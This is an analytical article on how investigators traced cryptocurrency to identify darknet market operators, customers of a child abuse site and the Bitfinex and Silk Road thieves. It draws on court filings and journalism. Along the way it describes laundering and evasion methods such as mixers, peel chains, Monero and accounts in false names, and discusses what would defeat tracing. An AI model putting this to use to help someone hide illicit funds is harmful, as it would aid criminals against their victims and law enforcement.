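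The BBC's *Dark web child abuse* reports that agencies identified suspects by tracing the site's cryptocurrency transactions. American court records support this for users who paid from exchange accounts. But about two thirds of those arrested were South Korean, and much less is public about how police found them. Some may also have paid from exchange accounts, and others may have left different clues on the server.

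Tracing could not identify users who never paid. The site also awarded points for uploading videos and recruiting new members, so somebody who produced abuse material could use the site without paying. To find these users, police needed the server, the videos or a mistake such as the Texas login.

### Son's sentences and the refusal to extradite

A South Korean court sentenced Son to 18 months in prison. The United States had indicted him on nine counts, one of which carried up to 30 years, and asked South Korea to extradite him when he finished the sentence in April 2020.

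The High Court in Seoul refused to extradite Son that July. According to the BBC's *South Korea rejects US extradition request over child abuse website*, the judges thought sending him abroad might hamper South Korean investigations into sexual exploitation, and added that their decision did not exonerate him. AFP contrasted his 18-month sentence with the 15-year terms several American users had received. Greenberg says about 400,000 people signed a petition to keep the judge from being considered for South Korea's Supreme Court.

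Son was later tried again, for concealing criminal proceeds. He admitted turning about 400 million won, roughly $300,000, into cash through several cryptocurrency accounts to make it harder to trace, Kim reports in *Son Jung-woo, Operator of Welcome to Video, Admits to Crime Proceeds Concealment*. He received two more years in prison and a fine of 5 million won, and an appeals court upheld the sentence in November 2022, according to The Korea Times' *Appellate court upholds 2-yr prison term for child porn website operator* (2022). His two prison terms total three and a half years, which is less than some of his customers served.

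### Would tracing find more careful buyers?

Few investigations have such favourable conditions. The customers used regulated exchanges under their own names, and the operator cashed out through accounts that identified him. Because the site's points could only be used to download videos, a payment was good evidence of a crime. Investigators then used the seized database to confirm what each customer had received.

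A customer who bought bitcoin from another person for cash would have been harder to find, though police can sometimes identify the seller from exchange records and ask who the buyer was. A customer who paid in Monero would also have been harder to find, but the site didn't accept it. Greenberg also says that most sites of this kind don't charge at all, which leaves no payments to trace.

Police have continued to find people who pay for child sexual abuse material. German police investigated the site Kidflix and identified 1,275 users around the world who had paid in cryptocurrency or earned access by uploading. Using information from the German police, Britain's National Crime Agency identified 63 users in the United Kingdom who had paid in cryptocurrency. Tracing was therefore still of some use after the publicity about Welcome to Video, but the worldwide total includes uploaders, and police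 may have identified some of the payers by other means.

Chainalysis says it has since mapped the payments of another large abuse site and passed leads to police forces, according to Blockchain.News' *Chainalysis Uncovers Cryptocurrency Network of Major Darkweb CSAM Website*. The company is describing its own product, and mapping payments is only the first step towards an arrest. The number of identified users also doesn't show how many others paid without being found, so nobody knows what share of these buyers tracing can still reach.

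## Did tracing or careless mistakes bring down the darknet markets?

A darknet market is a website, reachable only through Tor or similar software, where independent sellers offer drugs, stolen data and other illegal goods for cryptocurrency. The market usually holds the buyer's payment until the goods arrive, then takes a commission and pays the seller.

Jong Woo Son of Welcome to Video exposed his server's IP address, and several darknet market operators made equally basic mistakes. FBI agent Nicholas Phirippidis, who worked on the AlphaBay case, said that criminals on the dark web try to protect their identities but "every once in a while, they'll make the smallest mistake". According to Fordham News (2018), he added that investigators usually link a pseudonym to a name this way. Lawfare's *Cybercrime Roundup* suggested that AlphaBay's operator, Alexandre Cazes, might still be anonymous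 if he had taken a safety guide for the site's users seriously. If both are right, tracing added little, and a careful operator would have been safe.

### The first clue in each case

The table gives the earliest clue to each market's operators that the authorities or reporters have made public. Investigators may have had earlier ones.

| Market | First known clue | What tracing added | How police secured the money |
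|---|---|---|---|
| Silk Road, 2013 | Old forum posts, one with Ross Ulbricht's email address | Linked the site's servers to his laptop | Seized the laptop while it was open |
| AlphaBay, 2017 | Cazes's email address in the site's welcome message | Led to exchange accounts in his and his wife's names | Seized an open laptop and had accounts frozen abroad |
| Hansa, 2017 | An exposed server with chat logs that named both operators | Found the market's new servers | Secretly took over the running site |
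| Wall Street Market, 2019 | A server (nobody has explained how police found it), then a failing VPN connection | Tied a third administrator to the site | Arrested the administrators as they were taking customers' money |
| Hydra, 2022 | Tips that the servers were in Germany | No known part in finding the servers | Seized about 543 bitcoin along with the servers |
| Incognito, 2024 | The market's servers, then payments from an administrator's wallet | Led to an exchange account in the operator's name | Obtained a guilty plea and an agreement to forfeit about $105 million |
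| Archetyp, 2025 | Not public | Europol credits financial tracing but gives no details | Seized assets worth about €7.8 million in raids |

Ulbricht advertised Silk Road on a Bitcoin forum in 2011 under the name altoid. An IRS investigator found an archived copy of the post, then a second post by altoid that gave Ulbricht's Gmail address, according to Vice's *Alleged Dark Web Kingpin Doxed Himself With His Personal Hotmail Address*. Wired's *The Untold Story of Silk Road Part 2* describes a separate lead that took FBI agents to Iceland. Neither lead is known to have come from the Bitcoin ledger.

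Much less is public about Hydra and Archetyp. German police closed Hydra, a huge Russian-language market, after months of looking for its servers, and US prosecutors charged a Russian whose company had allegedly hosted them. Archetyp's suspected operator was a German living in Barcelona. Archetyp accepted only Monero, so investigators could not have followed its customers' payments by ordinary tracing.

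Incognito is the best example of tracing that identified a suspect. After searching the market's servers, FBI agents followed payments from a wallet they attributed to its administrator and reached an exchange account in the name of Rui-Siang Lin. Money from the market had also paid for a web domain Lin registered in his own name. Lin pleaded guilty in December 2024.

Police don't always pursue a market's operators. Operation TorNado, which ran from May 2025 to October 2026, led to the arrest of 354 people, described as sellers and buyers in *354 dark web vendors and buyers arrested in Operation TorNado* (Zorz, 2026). Police also seized more than $234 million in cryptocurrency and cash, according to *Map shows global dark web crackdown as FBI announces arrests* (King, 2026). These totals don't show how investigators identify the people who run the markets.

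### AlphaBay's welcome email

AlphaBay opened in 2014 and had about 40,000 sellers and 200,000 users when it closed. In its forfeiture complaint, which Lawfare quotes, the US government estimated that addresses associated with the site received about 839,000 bitcoin, worth roughly $450 million, between May 2015 and February 2017. At a commission of 2 to 4 percent, Cazes would have earned between $9 million and $18 million on these payments.

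In December 2014, AlphaBay's forum sent new members a welcome email. Its header, technical information that most readers never look at, included Cazes's personal Hotmail address, which contained the nickname Alex and the last two digits of his birth year. The site soon corrected the mistake, but one recipient kept the email for two years. Phirippidis said somebody leaked it to an agent in Fresno, California, after the agent arrested two AlphaBay sellers.

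Investigators searched for other uses of the address and found a 2008 post on a technology forum. The Los Angeles Times (2017) reports that the post was in French. Its author used the same pseudonym as AlphaBay's administrator, Alpha02, and gave Cazes's full name. Cazes had removed much of his past from the internet, but archives kept copies.

The evidence was so convenient that investigators suspected a trap. Greenberg told Apple News that the tipster might have been trying to deceive them or frame Cazes. The 2008 post would have been hard to fake because it was six years older than AlphaBay, but someone who wanted to frame Cazes could have found it and adopted his old pseudonym.

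### The separate search through AlphaBay's bitcoin

At about the same time, two FBI analysts in Washington were trying to identify Alpha02 by tracing alone. They started from how people react to an exit scam, in which a market's operators disappear with their customers' money. Customers of other markets tend to withdraw their coins for fear of the same theft, but an administrator has no such fear because nobody else can run off with the market's funds.

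The analysts therefore looked for AlphaBay addresses where unusually large sums had stayed put through several of these scares. When the coins moved, the analysts followed them to an exchange account held by Cazes. They eventually traced more than a dozen trails to accounts in his name or his wife's. According to Phirippidis, FBI analysts also worked out how to follow money through AlphaBay's own mixer, which the site had advertised as foolproof.

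A large, untouched balance is only weak evidence of who owns it, since a rich and careless seller might also leave coins alone. The exchange records made the case much stronger, because separate trails kept leading to the person named in the email. Greenberg considers the result beyond dispute.

It is less certain that tracing would have found Cazes without the tip. The exchange knew his name, so tracing alone could have identified him. But the public accounts don't establish whether the exchange answered before the analysts heard about Cazes from the Fresno team. If they already had his name, it would have been easier to decide which trails to pursue.

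By May 2017, prosecutor Paul Hemesath had combined the evidence in one chart, with Cazes on the left and Alpha02 on the right. Greenberg's *The Hunt for the Dark Web's Biggest Kingpin, Part 3* (2022) describes the lines between them as blockchain connections from Reactor, conventional payments, usernames and email addresses. No single link proved the case, but the team agreed that the links could not all be coincidences.

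Investigators still needed Cazes's laptop. PayPal records helped them by showing that he subscribed to a forum for pickup artists. He had posted there that his laptop encrypted itself whenever he closed the lid. The forum also displayed a green figure beside his name when he was online.

On July 5, 2017, undercover officers in Bangkok drew Cazes outside by crashing a car into his gate. He had logged in to AlphaBay as its administrator to restart the server after police caused an outage, and they found his laptop open and unencrypted. US authorities and their foreign partners froze millions of dollars in cryptocurrency, according to the DEA's *AlphaBay, The Largest Online 'dark Market,' Shut Down* (2017).

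Cazes died in a Thai jail cell about a week later. US and Thai authorities called it suicide, which his mother and lawyer dispute. His death meant that no defence expert challenged the tracing at a trial. Nobody opposed the government's claim to his assets, and the US District Court for the Eastern District of California awarded them by default in 2018.

### Wall Street Market's three administrators

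Wall Street Market advertised about 5,400 sellers and 1.15 million customers in April 2019. Three Germans ran it under the names coder420, Kronos and TheOne. FBI agent Leroy Shelton set out the evidence against Tibo Lousee, Jonathan Kalla and Klaus-Martin Frost in the US Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2019).

Around April 2018, Dutch police copied a server that handled the market's cryptocurrency. One of its files listed the IP addresses of other servers, including several in Germany. German police copied the market's database, which contained conversations between the administrators and showed that they split the profits equally each month.

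The administrators reached these servers through virtual private networks (VPNs), which hid their IP addresses. One administrator's VPN connection sometimes failed while his computer stayed connected to the market, which exposed his real address. That address belonged to a mobile internet stick registered under a false name. German police tracked the stick's signal and found it in use at Lousee's home and at the company where he worked as a programmer. His account on a code-sharing website was called codexx420, much like the administrator's pseudonym.

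Kalla's VPN did not fail, but police noticed that an internet connection at his home, registered to his mother, had contacted the VPN company at roughly the times when somebody was using its service to administer the market. This is much weaker evidence than an exposed address, because a VPN has many customers. After his arrest, Kalla admitted that he was Kronos.

Shelton described no exposed internet connection for Frost, and the case against him began with a PGP public key, which others use to encrypt messages that only the holder of the matching private key can read. TheOne had the same public key as dudebuy, a user of Hansa. That connected the two pseudonyms but did not identify anyone. The US Postal Inspection Service then linked Frost to the market through payments from three bitcoin wallets.

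| Wallet in the complaint | Link to the market | Link to Frost |
|---|---|---|
| Wallet 2 | Hansa listed it as dudebuy's wallet for refunds | Its money paid for a marketing service bought in the name "Martin Frost" |
| Wallet 4 | It later received money from Wallet 2 | It paid for two video game accounts registered to his email address |
| Wallet 5 | It later received commissions reserved for the market's administrators | It paid for another game account with the same email address |

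All three trails passed through a commercial mixer. Shelton wrote that postal investigators had managed to "de-mix" the payments but did not explain how or estimate the chance of error. The omission is important because a mistake in de-mixing can lead to another of the mixer's customers. But an error would be unlikely to produce Frost's details three times, unless investigators already suspected him and looked for paths that ended at his purchases. The complaint does not make clear whether they suspected him before they traced the payments.

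The postal investigators also concluded that the same people had run an earlier site, German Plaza Market, which disappeared with its customers' money in May 2016. Wallet 2 had received about 3,374 bitcoin believed to come from that market, and then sent money to another wallet, which made the first identifiable payments to Wall Street Market. Kalla confirmed after his arrest that he, coder420 and TheOne had run German Plaza. His admission is good evidence for this part of the tracing, though the complaint doesn't show whether police had already told him their theory.

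In April 2019 the administrators began taking their customers' money again. The US Department of Justice put the amount at about $11 million. German police arrested all three men on April 23 and 24 and found Lousee's computer unlocked.

Mistakes and tracing contributed differently to each man's arrest. A technical failure exposed Lousee, and the timing of his connections implicated Kalla. For Frost, investigators needed the ledger as well as his reused key and the purchases he had made under his own name.

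### When the mistake was a payment

Frost's purchases could count as either carelessness or tracing, depending on the account of the case, and so could the payments that helped the police find Hansa's servers.

The security company Bitdefender found an old Hansa server that was not protected by Tor and told Europol. Dutch and German police seized that server and five others in 2016. On them they found 17,000 messages between the market's two operators, who sometimes used their full names. One had even given his home address. The police now knew whom to arrest, but they wanted to take over the market secretly, and the seizure had alarmed the operators, who moved the active servers.

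For about six months, the Dutch police could not find them. Then they used Reactor to look up bitcoin addresses from the messages and followed the transactions to BitPay, a company that lets people spend cryptocurrency at ordinary businesses. BitPay's records showed that the operators had rented servers from a company in Lithuania. On June 20, 2017, the Dutch police took control of Hansa. When AlphaBay closed two weeks later, thousands of its users moved to Hansa, which the police were now running.

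The operators had made a mistake by discussing the payments, but the messages alone didn't reveal where the new servers were, and tracing alone would have had no starting point. Much the same happened with Lin, who paid for a web domain in his own name with money from Incognito. Solving such cases took both the mistake and the ledger.

### What court filings leave out

Court filings are an unreliable guide to how an investigation began. Shelton stated that the affidavit was meant only to show probable cause and did not contain everything he knew. Prosecutors can choose the evidence that is easiest to explain, and an email address is much easier to explain to a judge than a secret method of analysis. CoinJournal's *AlphaBay Admin Had $8 Million in Bitcoin and Altcoins* reported that the AlphaBay complaint did not explain how investigators had obtained some of their evidence.

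One of the omissions was how investigators found AlphaBay's main server. Prosecutors told Greenberg only that they had used "advanced analysis". He learned from several sources that the IRS and Chainalysis had developed a secret technique for finding the IP address of a darknet site's bitcoin wallet. The technique presumably relied on network traffic rather than tracing. But it worked because the site used bitcoin, and it didn't depend on Cazes leaving his email address in a message.

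Agencies have reasons to hide methods they still use and to advertise ones that may frighten criminals. The public record may therefore understate what investigators can do. It can also exaggerate the importance of tracing, as when Don Fort of the IRS credited it with locating the Welcome to Video server.

### The operators nobody has caught

Almost everyone who runs a large website for years will make some mistake, and investigators who know a suspect's name have good reason to search for it. Suppose 90 of 100 market operators make a revealing mistake, and police catch half of the 100 by methods unrelated to those mistakes. About 45 of the 50 they catch will still have made one. Anyone who studied only the arrests might conclude that carelessness had caused them.

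To test that conclusion, a researcher would need to compare the people who were caught with those who were not, but nobody has a list of the second group. AlphaBay's second in command, for example, escaped in 2017 and had returned by September 2021, according to Wired's *He Escaped the Dark Web's Biggest Bust. Now He's Back* (2021). The people behind German Plaza Market also seemed to have escaped in 2016. If they had retired instead of opening Wall Street Market, they might never have been arrested.

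Operators who escape may still be caught later. Empire Market closed in 2020 when its operators disappeared, but one of its creators was sentenced to 40 years in prison in October 2026, according to the US Department of Justice's *Co-Creator of Dark Web Marketplace Sentenced to 40 Years in Federal Prison* (2026).

### What if the operator makes no mistakes?

The claim that careless mistakes brought down the markets is partly right. Such mistakes gave investigators their first known clue to the operators of Silk Road, AlphaBay and Hansa, and to Lousee. Tracing more often confirmed a suspect, found more of the suspect's accounts or located a server. Incognito is the clearest exception, and the FBI analysts' work on AlphaBay may be another.

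If an operator made no personal mistakes, investigators would have no old posts, exposed connections or careless conversations to work from. Those are the quickest routes to a name, but investigators could still follow the money. Cazes's exchange accounts would have existed without the welcome email, and opening an account in one's own name is a normal way to turn bitcoin into cash, even if it looks careless afterwards. Tracing could therefore still identify an operator who made no technical mistakes but eventually needed a bank, exchange or shop that kept customer records.

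If the money never reached such a record, police could not get a name from the ledger, and tracing alone did not solve that problem in any of the cases in the table. They would need another source of evidence, such as an informant, a seized server or another person's mistake. Frost's key became useful only because Dutch police had seized Hansa, a market run by other people, two years before his arrest.

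## How were 94,000 of the bitcoin stolen from Bitfinex recovered?

In August 2016, a hacker broke into Bitfinex, one of the world's largest cryptocurrency exchanges, and sent 119,754 bitcoin, then worth about $71 million, to a single outside wallet in more than 2,000 transactions. Most of the coins stayed there for more than five years, visible to anyone with a blockchain explorer.

US agents traced some of the coins that did move to a married couple in New York, Ilya Lichtenstein and Heather Morgan. Janczewski, an IRS agent who had worked on the Welcome to Video investigation, set out the evidence in *Statement of Facts* in February 2022, when the government charged the couple with conspiring to launder the money.

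### From the wallet to AlphaBay and beyond

In about January 2017, somebody began moving coins out of the wallet in small amounts. Some went through peel chains to accounts at AlphaBay, the darknet market that police closed that July. The public trail usually ends when a customer deposits coins at a market or an exchange, but Janczewski's charts continue it and number the individual AlphaBay accounts. The statement doesn't explain how agents did this, but they probably had the market's own records.

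Very little of the stolen bitcoin had moved by the time AlphaBay closed. On August 1, 2017, Bitcoin's ledger split in two, and everyone who held bitcoin received an equal amount of a new currency, Bitcoin Cash, which they could spend with the same private keys. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) lists about 117,377 Bitcoin Cash among the property that an expert for Bitfinex traced to the theft. So the thief's wallet probably still held about that many bitcoin on the day of the split, and only about 2,400, or 2 percent, had left.

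At an American company that the statement calls only Exchange 1, coins from AlphaBay reached six accounts with email addresses from the same provider in India. Two similar accounts also used that provider, and all eight were in the names of people unconnected with the couple. In February and March 2017, the exchange asked the holders of seven accounts to prove their identities. Nobody answered, so it froze the accounts, which held more than $186,000 in cryptocurrency.

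Agents concluded that one person controlled all eight accounts. Some shared IP addresses, some were opened around the time of the theft, and some followed the same pattern of converting funds into currencies that hide their users' payments. This was a form of clustering based on customer records instead of the ledger. No single trait was common to every account, so agents relied on how the traits overlapped. They later found strong confirmation in a spreadsheet in Lichtenstein's online storage, which listed login details for six of the accounts and marked them "FROZEN".

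### The accounts in real names

The clearest link to Lichtenstein was an account at Exchange 5, another American company. Before Exchange 1 froze the suspicious accounts, somebody withdrew coins from several of them. These coins came together in a peel chain, and some reached Exchange 5 on about February 13, 2017. Lichtenstein had opened the receiving account in January 2015, more than a year before the theft, and had verified it with his driving licence and a photograph of himself. He used it to buy gold and had the dealer send the gold to his home.

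This deposit alone couldn't prove that Lichtenstein was laundering the money, because he might have bought the bitcoin from somebody else without knowing its history. But he received similar deposits that January, June and December, and stolen funds also reached his accounts at five other exchanges. He told the exchanges that his wealth came from early investment. In February 2017 he told one that he had acquired his first bitcoin in 2011, and in 2019 he told another that he had been investing and mining since 2013. But the ledger and the exchanges' records showed that much of the bitcoin came from accounts opened after the theft.

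Two of those accounts were at Exchange 4. Somebody had opened them in November 2017 in the names of two Russians, funded them entirely with about 20,000 Monero, and converted the Monero to bitcoin. Much of the bitcoin then went to accounts belonging to Lichtenstein, Morgan and their companies. When the exchange asked one of the supposed Russians for a bank or investment statement, the person stopped replying and abandoned about $155,000.

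Janczewski described no path from the stolen bitcoin to this Monero. The ledger was therefore good evidence of where the money went, but not of where it came from. To infer where it came from, agents relied on the false identities, the couple's untrue explanations and the resemblance to the earlier laundering.

A Walmart gift card connected both spouses to the money. From February 2019 to December 2020, about 177 bitcoin passed through a cluster of addresses that the two Russian-named accounts had largely funded. On May 3, 2020, somebody spent 0.057 bitcoin from this cluster on a $500 gift card. The buyer gave a Russian email address and connected through a cloud company in New York, whose records showed that Lichtenstein was renting the IP address. Somebody then used part of the card for three purchases in Morgan's name, with delivery to the couple's home. About 16 gift card purchases used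 bitcoin from the cluster, and all but one came from the same IP address.

The statement doesn't reveal which of these links agents found first. The account at Exchange 5 would have been enough to identify Lichtenstein, and the gift card tied Morgan to the same funds. Private companies also supplied information, and some may have hoped for a reward, since Bitfinex had offered up to 5 percent of any property recovered. Janczewski disclosed this possible motive and wrote that the government had taken it into account when vetting the leads.

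### Why a name wasn't enough

Agents could not seize the coins in the wallet without the private keys, and years passed between finding the coins and controlling them.

| Date | What agents had | What they could do with most of the stolen coins |
|---|---|---|
| From August 2016 | The location of the coins | Watch the wallet and trace any payment from it |
| By 2021 | Evidence pointing to Lichtenstein | Obtain search warrants |
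| 2021 | A copy of his encrypted files | Try to decrypt them |
| January 31, 2022 | The private keys | Move the coins |

One of Lichtenstein's email accounts came with online storage from an American provider. Agents obtained a copy of the stored files with a search warrant in 2021, but Lichtenstein had encrypted many of them. On January 31, 2022, agents decrypted several important files, one of which listed 2,000 addresses with their private keys. The agents had presumably had the keys for weeks or months before they could read them.

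Tracing then helped agents check the list they had found. Each address on it either held only coins from the theft or had never been used. By February 1 the agents had transferred about 94,636 bitcoin, then worth $3.629 billion, out of the wallet. They did this under a rule for emergencies, before a court issued the seizure warrant on February 4. They probably hurried because Lichtenstein could still have emptied the wallet if he had learned of their discovery.

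Police arrested the couple on February 8. The IRS's *Two arrested for alleged conspiracy to launder $4.5 billion in stolen cryptocurrency* (2022) called the seizure the Justice Department's largest ever. Much of its value came from the rise in bitcoin's price, as the same coins had been worth about $56 million when the hacker took them.

An exchange can freeze an account without knowing who the real customer is, as Exchange 1 did in 2017. But Exchange 1 could do nothing about the coins in the private wallet, even though their location was public.

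Tracing gave agents grounds to search Lichtenstein's accounts, and the search succeeded because he had stored the keys, in an encrypted file, with a company that had to obey a warrant. If he had kept his only copy on a hidden piece of paper, tracing could still have led to his arrest, but agents could not have seized the bitcoin until somebody found the paper or he gave up the keys. Agents also had to decrypt the file. Janczewski did not disclose how they did it, so the case is poor evidence that police can usually open such files.

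### Guilty pleas, sentences and an early release

As with Alexander Vinnik and the Mt. Gox coins, the evidence in 2022 tied Lichtenstein to the stolen bitcoin but didn't show that he had carried out the hack. On August 3, 2023, he admitted the hack and pleaded guilty to money laundering conspiracy. Morgan pleaded guilty to the same charge and to conspiracy to defraud the United States. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *2016 Bitfinex Hack*, Lichtenstein enlisted Morgan's help after he stole the bitcoin and devised the laundering plan.

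Prosecutors never charged anyone with the theft itself because the legal deadline had passed. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly sentenced Lichtenstein to five years in prison on November 14, 2024, and Morgan to 18 months four days later.

Lichtenstein left prison for home confinement in January 2026, about 14 months after his sentencing, according to Coin Insider's *U.S. Government Moves $606,000 in Bitfinex-Linked Bitcoin to Coinbase*. He qualified under the First Step Act, a 2018 law that lets federal prisoners earn earlier release through training and similar programmes. He has said he wants to work in cybersecurity.

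The government has taken control of more coins since the first seizure. Bitfinex's expert, Matthew Price, traced two further holdings, totalling about 15,085 bitcoin, to wallets the exchange controlled at the time of the theft. If Price is right, the government now has about 109,700 of the stolen bitcoin, or 92 percent. The court didn't explain in its opinion how the government obtained the additional coins. The Daily Hodl (2025) describes Lichtenstein as a cooperating government witness, so he may have surrendered the keys.

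### Who owns the recovered bitcoin?

After the theft, Bitfinex spread the loss by cutting every customer's account by about 36 percent, including accounts the hacker hadn't touched. It gave customers one token for each dollar they lost. They could sell the tokens, redeem them for a dollar each or exchange them for shares in Bitfinex's parent company. Bitfinex says that it has compensated its customers and that the recovered coins belong to the company.

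Some customers disagree, because getting their original coins back would be worth far more than compensation at the 2016 price. A customer who lost one bitcoin in August 2016 would have received tokens with a face value of roughly $600. In April 2026, a bitcoin was worth about $73,000.

In January 2025, the government proposed returning the contents of the hacker's wallet to Bitfinex, which The Daily Hodl wrongly reported as a court order. On April 4, 2025, Kollar-Kotelly ruled that Bitfinex would receive no restitution, meaning compensation as part of the criminal sentence. Bitfinex and its customers would have to make their claims in a separate forfeiture proceeding, where the court decides whether anyone has a better right to the property than the defendants had.

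The judge's main reason was the complexity of the competing claims. The government had also argued that neither Bitfinex nor its customers were legally "victims" of the crimes the couple had pleaded guilty to, because those crimes came after the hack. Bitfinex could still claim the coins after the ruling, but it had lost the quickest way to get them.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *United States v. Lichtenstein* (2025) explains that each customer's claim will depend on tracing ownership to specific forfeited property. Showing that Bitfinex owes the customer money isn't enough. The ledger shows which of the exchange's addresses the hacker emptied, but a customer may need Bitfinex's internal records to prove that one of those addresses held their coins. Bitfinex is competing with customers for the same property, and the government had already tried and failed to get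 a full list of account holders from the exchange.

The 16 customers who filed on time claimed about 4,270 bitcoin in total, along with some other currencies. One company, which the court calls XYZ Inc., claimed 2,770 of the bitcoin. Even if every customer won, Bitfinex could claim about 95 percent of the bitcoin from the hacker's wallet. The judge refused to let the proceeding become a dispute over the 36 percent cut, so customers would have to dispute it elsewhere.

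The government still holds the coins because of the claims. In March 2025, President Trump ordered the government to create a Strategic Bitcoin Reserve from bitcoin it had seized, although the Justice Department had recommended returning the Bitfinex coins. Coin Insider reported that federal wallets held about 328,361 bitcoin in April 2026 and that Bitfinex was still waiting for its share. If Bitfinex receives the coins, it plans first to pay the customers who hold its Recovery Right Tokens, which it issued to those who had chosen shares. It would then spend at least 80 percent of the remaining net proceeds on buying back and destroying LEO, another of its tokens.

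## Can a payment be traced years after it was made?

US agents seized most of the Bitfinex bitcoin more than five years after the theft. In two other cases they recovered bitcoin that thieves had taken from the drug market Silk Road eight or nine years earlier. The Bitcoin ledger still lists a payment after that long, even if a company has deleted its own records of the payment.

### What investigators gain by waiting

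Investigators may learn more about an old payment as time passes. Suppose the thief who copied Ana's keys moved her 0.8 bitcoin through several addresses in 2016, and the last one had no label. The trail would have looked useless. If an analytics firm discovered in 2019 that the last address belonged to a small exchange, the police could then ask the exchange about the three-year-old payment.

Better clustering rules also apply to old payments. Möser and Narayanan, for example, used their method to follow more darknet market money to exchanges without needing any new transactions. When police seize a service's database, they may learn the purpose of payments customers made years before.

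A thief can also create new evidence years later. If someone spends coins from a 2012 theft together with coins from a known account in 2021, the multi-input heuristic links the theft to that account. Anyone who sold the Bitcoin Cash created by the 2017 split had to sign with their old keys, which left a new trail on a second public ledger even if the original bitcoin had never moved. A thief therefore has to stay careful for as long as they hold the coins, and can't know what methods investigators will have in ten years.

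### What disappears with time

Evidence from outside the ledger is much less durable. US rules generally require exchanges to keep customer records for five years, and internet providers may delete their logs far sooner. If an exchange collapses, there may be nobody left to answer a subpoena. Kim Nilsson had to reconstruct the Mt. Gox thefts from leaked and incomplete logs. Witnesses forget, die or end up out of reach, as Alexander Vinnik did when the United States sent him back to Russia.

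Prosecutors must also charge most federal crimes within five years, a deadline they missed for the Bitfinex hack. The deadline for civil forfeiture, a lawsuit against the property itself, runs from when the government discovers the offence, so it can sometimes take coins from a thief it can no longer prosecute.

The trail may also pass through a system that hides it. Waiting can help investigators trace coins through a mixer if police eventually seize its records, as they did with BestMixer's. It helps much less with Monero. Once a thief has sold the coins, following them further leads only to the buyers.

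### Individual X and a payment to BTC-e

By October 25, 2013, the US government had seized about 173,991 bitcoin in the Silk Road case, according to the DEA's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Seizure Of Additional $28 Million Worth Of Bitcoins* (2013). Two thieves had already taken about 120,000 more from Silk Road.

In 2020, investigators hired a company to analyse Silk Road's transactions. Fifty-four of these looked suspicious and had sent 70,411 bitcoin to two addresses. Bitcoin Magazine's *Government Seizes 69,730 Bitcoin ($1 Billion) Tied To Silk Road* (2020) identifies the company as Chainalysis and dates the transfers to 2012 and 2013. Ten took place at about 3:59 a.m. and were for exactly 2,500 bitcoin each, while most ordinary withdrawals were for less than 100. Silk Road's database did not list any of the 54 as a withdrawal by a seller or an employee. Prosecutors therefore concluded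 in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Forfeiture* (2020) that somebody had stolen the coins.

On April 9, 2013, 69,471 of the coins moved to a single address. Two years later, 101 of them, worth about $23,700, went to the exchange BTC-e. The rest stayed there until November 3, 2020, when a person prosecutors identified only as Individual X signed an agreement to give them up. The government took custody of 69,370 bitcoin, worth about $1 billion, the same day. Individual X presumably handed over the private key or signed the transfer.

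Prosecutors accused Individual X of hacking Silk Road, but to explain how they had identified this person, they mentioned only a transaction related to the address. It may well have been the payment to BTC-e, because the US authorities had that exchange's records by then. If so, Individual X lost the other 69,370 bitcoin because of a payment of 101. But BTC-e asked its customers for so little information that investigators would have needed further evidence to identify the account's owner. Ross Ulbricht had also discovered Individual X's online identity and threatened the thief to get the bitcoin back, so his seized laptop may have contained a clue.

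A firm called Battle Born Investments also claimed the coins. Fortune (2025) reported that on December 30, 2024, a judge allowed the government to sell them. They were worth $6.5 billion at the time.

### James Zhong's popcorn tin

James Zhong took about 50,000 bitcoin from Silk Road in September 2012 by exploiting its withdrawal system. The IRS's *Historic $3.36 billion cryptocurrency seizure and conviction in connection with Silk Road* (2022) describes how he opened about nine accounts, deposited between 200 and 2,000 bitcoin and triggered more than 140 transactions in rapid succession. On September 19 he deposited 500 bitcoin and, less than five seconds later, withdrew 500 bitcoin five times within one second, for a profit of 2,000.

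Within days, Zhong had combined the coins into two large holdings. After Bitcoin Cash split from Bitcoin in 2017, he traded his 50,000 Bitcoin Cash for about 3,500 bitcoin on an overseas cryptocurrency exchange. That sale, five years after the theft, left investigators another trail.

On November 9, 2021, agents searched Zhong's house in Gainesville, Georgia. They recovered 50,676 bitcoin, then worth $3.36 billion, nearly all of it from the theft. They found the keys to most of it on devices in an underground floor safe and on a small computer hidden under blankets in a popcorn tin. Zhong voluntarily surrendered another 1,004 bitcoin from March 2022 onwards.

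US Attorney Damian Williams credited cryptocurrency tracing and "good old-fashioned police work", and he thanked the police in Athens, Georgia. The clue that led to Zhong isn't identified in the announcement, but the Bitcoin Cash sale is one possibility.

Zhong pleaded guilty to wire fraud in November 2022, ten years after the crime. He had presumably waived the time limit for prosecution, as defendants can as part of a plea agreement. The IRS's *Silk Road dark web fraud defendant sentenced following seizure and forfeiture* (2023) gives his sentence as one year and one day in prison.

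### The LuBian coins and the case against Chen Zhi

In December 2020, about 127,000 bitcoin, then worth some $3.5 billion, left wallets connected with LuBian, which mined bitcoin in China and Iran. Nobody reported a theft for years. The coins did not move again until June 2024, according to Elliptic's analysis in Bloomberg Government's *US's Mysterious $15 Billion Crypto Haul Faces Questions in Court* (2026).

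On October 14, 2025, US prosecutors announced that the government had the coins, by then worth about $15 billion. They also announced charges of conspiracy to commit wire fraud and money laundering against Chen Zhi, the founder of the Cambodian conglomerate Prince Group. The US Department of Justice's *Chairman of Prince Group Indicted for Operating Cambodian Forced-Labor Scam Compounds* accuses Chen of holding workers in compounds and forcing them to befriend people online and talk those people into fake investments. Chen denies the charges.

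The U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint In Rem* (2025) reports what the FBI found when it traced the source of coins paid from 2018 to 2020. One address carried the note "Lubian.com" on the blockchain, and three others had spent coins together with it. Only 30 percent of the money these four addresses received was newly mined, compared with more than 80 percent for a typical mining business. Coins from an exchange had also passed through a shared address in nearly the same amounts and at nearly the same times as coins from a mining pool. The FBI inferred that somebody had tried to pass off the exchange coins as mining income.

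This is good evidence of disguise, but it doesn't show that the coins came from fraud victims. Many came from a Chinese exchange that doesn't answer US legal requests, so agents probably couldn't see who had deposited them. The complaint traces one Californian victim's money to an address Chen was monitoring, but the victim paid in July and August 2021, after the bitcoin had left the wallets. To link the coins to crime, prosecutors relied partly on Prince Group's internal records, which suggested that its legitimate businesses earned at most several hundred million dollars a year. They also cited an associate's boast that the group had made over $30 million a day from scams and related crimes in 2018.

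The government has not explained how it got the coins. It says Chen controlled 25 addresses that held them in December 2020 and personally kept the seed phrases, which are lists of words that wallet software can use to recreate private keys. Prosecutors did not mention a hack, and wrote that the coins were "subsequently transferred" and are now in US custody.

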